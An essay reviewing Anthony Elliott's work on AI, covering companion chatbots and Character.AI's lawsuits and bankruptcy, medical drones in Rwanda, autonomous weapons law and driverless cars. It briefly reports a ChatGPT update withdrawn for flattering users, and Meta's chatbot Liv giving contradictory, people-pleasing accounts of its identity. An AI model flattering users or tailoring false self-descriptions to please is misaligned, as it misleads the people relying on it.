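None of these studies measures identity. Loneliness scales measure how often people feel they lack company, while Elliott's claim is about who they become, and four weeks is a very short time in which to see that change. Testing his claim would mean following teenagers for years, comparing heavy users with similar people who hardly use companions, and looking at how they describe themselves and what they expect from friends. It would also require a definition of "a new sense of personal identity" that some result could contradict, and Elliott hasn't supplied one.

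### Character.AI

The most serious allegations concern Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. She alleged that the company had designed a product that drew children into intense and sexualised relationships and did not protect them. Other families also sued. In November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

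The cases were settled, so no trial established what part the chatbots played in these deaths. The lawsuits are still evidence that the attachments could be very strong and that parents often did not know about them. They also led the company to change what it would sell to children, which studies of loneliness had not done.

Character.AI, once worth over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). The bankruptcy is weak evidence about harm, since companies fail for many reasons. The aftermath bears directly on Elliott's claim about public and private life, because users' conversations had become an asset that creditors could sell. Forty-two attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early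 December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said user data would go with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

These users had more warning than the people whose Facebook profiles Cambridge Analytica harvested, but they had also disclosed far more than likes. They had talked as people do in what Goffman calls the backstage, where there is no audience to impress, and later found out that the service had kept a record of what they said.

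### *Algorithmic Intimacy*

Elliott returned to these themes in *Algorithmic Intimacy* (2023), which covers dating and sex apps, therapy chatbots and friendship technology, from Facebook to companions such as Replika. According to Brzeziński, Elliott gives algorithmic intimacy four distinguishing features. It is engineered through technology, whereas older forms of closeness grew out of emotional involvement. Users generally don't know how it works. It reduces communication to probabilities, which makes it superficial. People can carry on many such relationships at once.

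The third feature is the weakest. A language model does choose its words by probability, but a reply produced this way can still be thoughtful or useful to the person reading it. Researchers would have to study these conversations to find out whether they are shallow. Elliott has a stronger argument about what the apps leave out. Yao (2024), reviewing the book in the International Journal of Communication, quotes his view that automated intimacy is about "the elimination of unpredictability, uncertainty and ambivalence". A companion app is always available and almost always supportive, while a friend can be busy, bored or cross.

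Classical psychoanalysis takes patients back through painful feelings and memories, on the theory that understanding them will make patients freer. Elliott argues that therapy chatbots do the reverse, offering immediate encouragement and turning self-knowledge into something to manage. He calls the result "pathological optimism". (He uses Freud far more in *Algorithms of Anxiety*, which, according to Smithies, even interprets the Netflix series Squid Game through Freud's life and death drives.) The diagnosis has aged well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. But a company can correct flattery, so it may be a defect of certain products more than an inherent part of talking with machines.

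Elliott locates the danger in how people organise their lives around automation, and doesn't think the apps inevitably do harm. Akimaru (2025), reviewing the book in Japanese, notes his scepticism about Sherry Turkle, the MIT professor who argues that digital technology erodes human connection. In the words of the publisher's description of Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy*, "AI deepens the loneliness it claims to cure." The four-week trial fits Elliott's view slightly better than Turkle's, because outcomes varied so much with how people used the same kind of chatbot, but it can't settle the argument because it had no chatbot-free group.

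The best criticism of the book comes from Trauttmansdorff in Science & Technology Studies. He finds its cases thin. Elliott reports little about the people who design, monitor and repair these systems, or about the bugs and failures that users run into, and he writes about "the" user as if there were only one kind. Bishop, in *Intimate bonds*, makes a similar objection to Elliott's "we". She asks how many Australians, of what ages and backgrounds, use these technologies, and points out that the companies selling them gain from the assumption that everybody does.

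Elliott can partly answer this criticism. As Yao notes, his book includes individual accounts, such as a blogger's record of using the therapy chatbot Woebot and the screenshots that a man named Tim Daalderop shared of his talks with an emotional AI. But Trauttmansdorff and Bishop are right on this point, because people who publish their chats are unlikely to be typical, and a handful of them can't show how a lonely 14-year-old differs from a curious journalist.

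Elliott's omission of chatbot failures matters more than it might seem to. *The Subject of AI* (Black and Johanssen, 2025) begins with Liv, a Meta chatbot that described itself as Black and queer to the journalist Karen Attiah but had told another user it had Italian-American roots. When Attiah pressed it on the discrepancy, it confessed and said that talking to her had made it reclaim its true identity. Drawing on the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, Black and Johanssen argue that users imagine the chatbot as an authority that knows, and that its mistakes reveal what they wanted from it. Their evidence is mostly interpretive. Still, Liv's confession was as much tailored to please as its original story, and a theory of intimacy with machines should account for that.

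Akimaru raises a different problem, about how much choice Elliott thinks people have left. In *The Culture of AI* Elliott objected to treating people in the digital world as merely passive. In *Algorithmic Intimacy* he suggests that people who rely on numbers in their love lives may be trying to gain control. But a dating app that recommends partners works rather like an arranged match, because it narrows the choice before the user makes one. By 2024 Elliott was warning that people hand more and more of their decisions to algorithms. Akimaru doubts that he can keep defending people's agency without rethinking what agency means.

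## Drones, driverless cars and autonomous weapons

Elliott's chapter on driverless cars and new forms of warfare builds on an idea he had developed with John Urry, that the way people, goods and information move shapes the rest of social life. Sheller and Urry (2006) made this idea the basis of a field called mobilities research. They complained that much of social science had been "a-mobile" and treated travel as a "black box", a neutral way to reach the places where important things happened.

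A household with a car can live 20 miles from work. Once enough households do so, shops move to the ring road, buses lose passengers, and anyone without a car has trouble reaching a job or a doctor. Urry saw the car as part of a system that also included roads, fuel, suburbs and drivers' habits. The field also covers more than transport. Forum Vies Mobiles lists five kinds of movement: people travelling, objects changing hands, imaginative travel through pictures, virtual travel, and messages between people. In *Mobile Lives*, Elliott and Urry applied the approach to lives built around constant travel, including long-distance intimate relationships.

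Most of that research is about vehicles with human drivers. Elliott's 2019 article *Automated mobilities: From weaponized drones to killer bots* turned to machines that steer or decide partly for themselves. In *The transformation of mobility*, Elliott and Boyd (2020) call the resulting systems "mobilities 3.0" and use military AI as their case study. They argue that the effects will depend on decisions people make now. This is hard to dispute, but it would be more useful if they specified who makes those decisions, because automating a vehicle moves decisions from the driver or pilot to somebody else, who could be a software company, a regulator or a commander.

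### Blood deliveries in Rwanda

*The Culture of AI* uses drones to show that one technology can save lives and take them. Elliott cites American drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which according to "some reports" killed thousands of innocent people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which kept one of the fullest counts, estimated about 900 to 2,200 civilian deaths across those two countries, Somalia and Yemen, so "thousands" is at the top of the range. More importantly, crews flew those aircraft remotely and decided when to fire, so the strikes are poor evidence about AI.

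Calling this one technology is also a stretch. The American drones were large military aircraft carrying missiles, while the drones that deliver blood in Rwanda are light planes that hold less than two kilograms. The small quadcopters that soldiers in Ukraine have fitted with grenades would be a better example of one technology with both military and civilian uses, since the same model can be used to film weddings.

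Elliott chose a good example of drones saving lives. Rwanda signed a contract with Zipline, a Californian company, to fly blood and medicines to rural hospitals, where the roads are slow and sometimes dangerous in the rainy season. The drones delivered 12,733 blood orders between March 2017 and December 2019. The average emergency flight took about 50 minutes, 79 minutes less than researchers estimated for the same trip by road. The review *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* reports that delivery times were 61% shorter and that the amount of blood that expired before use fell by 67%.

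Jeon, Lucarelli, Song and colleagues, in *Frontiers in Operations*, tested whether Zipline's faster deliveries reduced patient deaths in Rwanda. Because Zipline reached hospitals at different times, they could compare the change at each hospital after the drones arrived with the change over the same months at hospitals still waiting for them. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any improvement that was happening everywhere in Rwanda anyway. Penn Today reports that hospital deaths from severe bleeding after childbirth fell by 51% and deaths among trauma patients by 30%. Hospitals also cut their stocks of red blood cells by 63%, because they could order more when they needed them.

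The rollout was not random, so the hospitals that got drones early may have been improving faster for other reasons. The result is more believable because the reductions in deaths were concentrated in hospitals near the drone base, which also gave more transfusions, especially of platelets and plasma that they could not keep in stock. A woman who is bleeding heavily may not have time to wait for a long flight. More distant hospitals gained too, but mostly by wasting less blood. The review of emergency drones treats the 51% as unconfirmed because its only sources for the figure were outside peer-reviewed journals. That objection no longer applies, since the study has been published in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*.

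AI may account for only part of this. The planes fly themselves, but along planned routes, and most of the benefit comes from going over the hills instead of around them. Government permission mattered at least as much as software. In *Making space for drones*, Lockhart, While and colleagues compare Rwanda with Tanzania, where regulators gradually closed the airspace to drones as companies proposed more ambitious deliveries. Rwanda first banned unregulated drones, then worked with Zipline to set up designated corridors. The researchers worry that a few trusted companies will control the lower airspace. By 2026 Zipline was working in six countries and had made more than two million deliveries, which makes this concern more pressing.

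Elliott's droneport example has held up less well. He reports that Rwanda had announced the location of the world's first droneport, designed by the architect Norman Foster, and that robotics start-ups would operate across a national network of them. According to Parcel and Postal Technology International, the plan was to have three buildings by 2020, from which drones could supply 44% of the country, and eventually more than 40 buildings. The Norman Foster Foundation's *Norman Foster’s prototype for the world’s smallest airport goes on show* (2016) described a larger ambition of a droneport in every small African town by 2030.

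The medical drone service that Elliott described did spread, but the Rwandan droneport was apparently never built. The only finished structure in the Norman Foster Foundation's own history of the project is a prototype that its partners built for the 2016 architecture biennale in Venice. Foster's team had expected cargo drones to carry 14 kilograms over 80 kilometres by 2023, and drones with loads that heavy need somewhere to land. Zipline's planes take off from the company's own bases and drop small packages by parachute, so a hospital needs little more than a patch of open ground.

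### Taranis

Elliott's example of an autonomous weapon is Taranis, a stealth drone. He writes that French and British contractors developed it for the Royal Air Force and that it can use AI to select and engage targets. He says the project costs over $2 billion and aims to provide autonomous drones by 2030.

This seems to combine two projects. Taranis was a £185 million British demonstrator, an aircraft built for testing, not combat. It was meant to show that Britain could build a drone able to carry out strikes "under the control of a human operator", according to BAE Systems' *Taranis*. It could fly to an area and look for targets by itself, but it then had to send what it found to people on the ground, who would decide whether to attack. The $2 billion seems to be the £1.54 billion that Britain and France said in 2016 they would put into a joint combat drone, which was to draw on Taranis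 and the French demonstrator nEUROn.

Taranis had finished its last test flights by December 2015, three years before the book came out. The joint drone with France never got far, because by early 2019 France was working more closely with Germany. According to Airforce Technology, the development of Taranis ended and was folded into the nEUROn effort. Britain then tried a cheaper combat drone called Mosquito, but cancelled it at the design stage (UK Defence Journal, *Mosquito drone project swatted*). In July 2026 BAE unveiled another combat drone, Brontanax, which is meant to fly alongside crewed fighters (Shephard Media, *FIA 2026*, 2026). Taranis won't be in service in 2030, but Britain may still have another combat drone with some autonomy by then.

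### Does a human have to fire?

Elliott also says current international law requires that a human operator fire the weapon. No treaty contains that rule. The main relevant law is the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, much of which is customary law and so also binds states that never joined it. It requires people who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Many lawyers conclude that a commander must understand a weapon well enough to predict and limit what it will do. This requires human judgement at some stage of an attack, possibly hours before a shot, which is much weaker than requiring a person to pull the trigger.

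Existing weapons also contradict Elliott's version. Some warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without anyone approving each burst, and a sea mine has no operator. The American defence department officially defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Bächle and Bareis, *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, 2025). American policy asks for appropriate human judgement over the use of such weapons but does not prohibit them.

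Governments have argued for years about whether to create something like the rule that Elliott took for granted, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. But the convention makes decisions by consensus, so any state can block them.

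Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal became weaker. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday it mentioned a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning the text still committed states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", though no longer necessarily a treaty. Russia objected to both "negotiate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

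Løvold plainly wanted a treaty, but news reports agree about the outcome. According to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), the agreement was watered down after opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, and leaves open whether any new measures will be binding. Farge's (2026) report of the same title describes it as a pledge of further discussions to develop rules within two years. The same three states could also block those rules. Elliott and Boyd were right that much depends on decisions, but in this case a few governments could stop the majority from making one.

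Whether autonomous weapons are already in use depends on the definition. In Geneva, the head of Stop Killer Robots said that armies were deploying the technology on the battlefield, including AI that helps with targeting. Bächle and Bareis regard weapons completely beyond human control as largely a "conceptual possibility". Both can be true, as some drones in Ukraine show. The operator picks a target and the drone flies the last stretch itself, so jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack. Because a person selected the target, the American definition wouldn't count the drone as autonomous. These small, cheap drones have brought automation into combat sooner than any aircraft like Taranis.

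### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have spread faster than the social changes that Elliott and his colleagues expected from them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began charging passengers in Phoenix on 5 December 2018, two weeks before *The Culture of AI* came out. An employee still sat behind the wheel, and Waymo did not open fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix until 2020.

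Outside the book, Elliott treats the subject most directly in *Autonomous automobilities*, an article with three colleagues (Bissell, Birtchnell and colleagues, 2018). They criticise popular discussion for assuming that the technology will determine its own effects, and social scientists for concentrating on regulation, safety and efficiency. They ask how driverless vehicles might change inequality, work, the experience of travel, and the wider systems that vehicles belong to. They call their approach speculative, so the article provides questions for later research more than forecasts to check. Cohen, Stilgoe and colleagues (2020), in *A constructive role for social science in the development of automated vehicles*, also found most social science on the subject "narrowly framed".

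Waymo reported 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, across six American metropolitan areas. Americans make hundreds of millions of trips a day, so Waymo was still carrying passengers on only roughly one trip in ten thousand. In October 2023 a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in 2024.

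The best evidence so far is about safety, one of the topics that Bissell and colleagues thought had received too much attention. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), writing in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason for others to repeat the analysis, though small errors in the comparison couldn't explain such a large gap. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, so 56.7 million miles is too few to show much about deaths.

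Waymo's effect on jobs depends more on its scale than on its safety record. If a ride-hailing driver makes two trips an hour in a 40-hour week, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides equal the work of about 5,000 full-time drivers. The number who lost work is probably lower, because some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. Waymo also needs people to clean and charge the cars and to help when one gets stuck. Five thousand drivers is a lot for San Francisco or Phoenix, but too few to show up in national employment figures. If Waymo grew a hundredfold, the effect would show up there too.

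Inequality may depend on where the companies operate. They started in large cities, where many people can pay for a ride. The Japanese villages that are losing buses for lack of drivers need the technology more but have far fewer passengers to share the cost.

Any change in cities and daily routines would come from how people travel once they no longer have to drive, which researchers can study without driverless cars. In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, Mustapha Harb and colleagues (2018) simulated self-driving cars by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for 60 hours in one week. The chauffeur could also run errands without the owner on board. The participants' cars covered 83% more miles than in an ordinary week. If millions of people did the same, traffic would get much worse and living far from work would become easier to bear,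 which is the kind of system-wide change Urry had in mind. But the participants probably travelled more than they would have in the long run, because the chauffeur was free and available for only a week. Robotaxis that charge for every ride also give passengers a reason to travel less.
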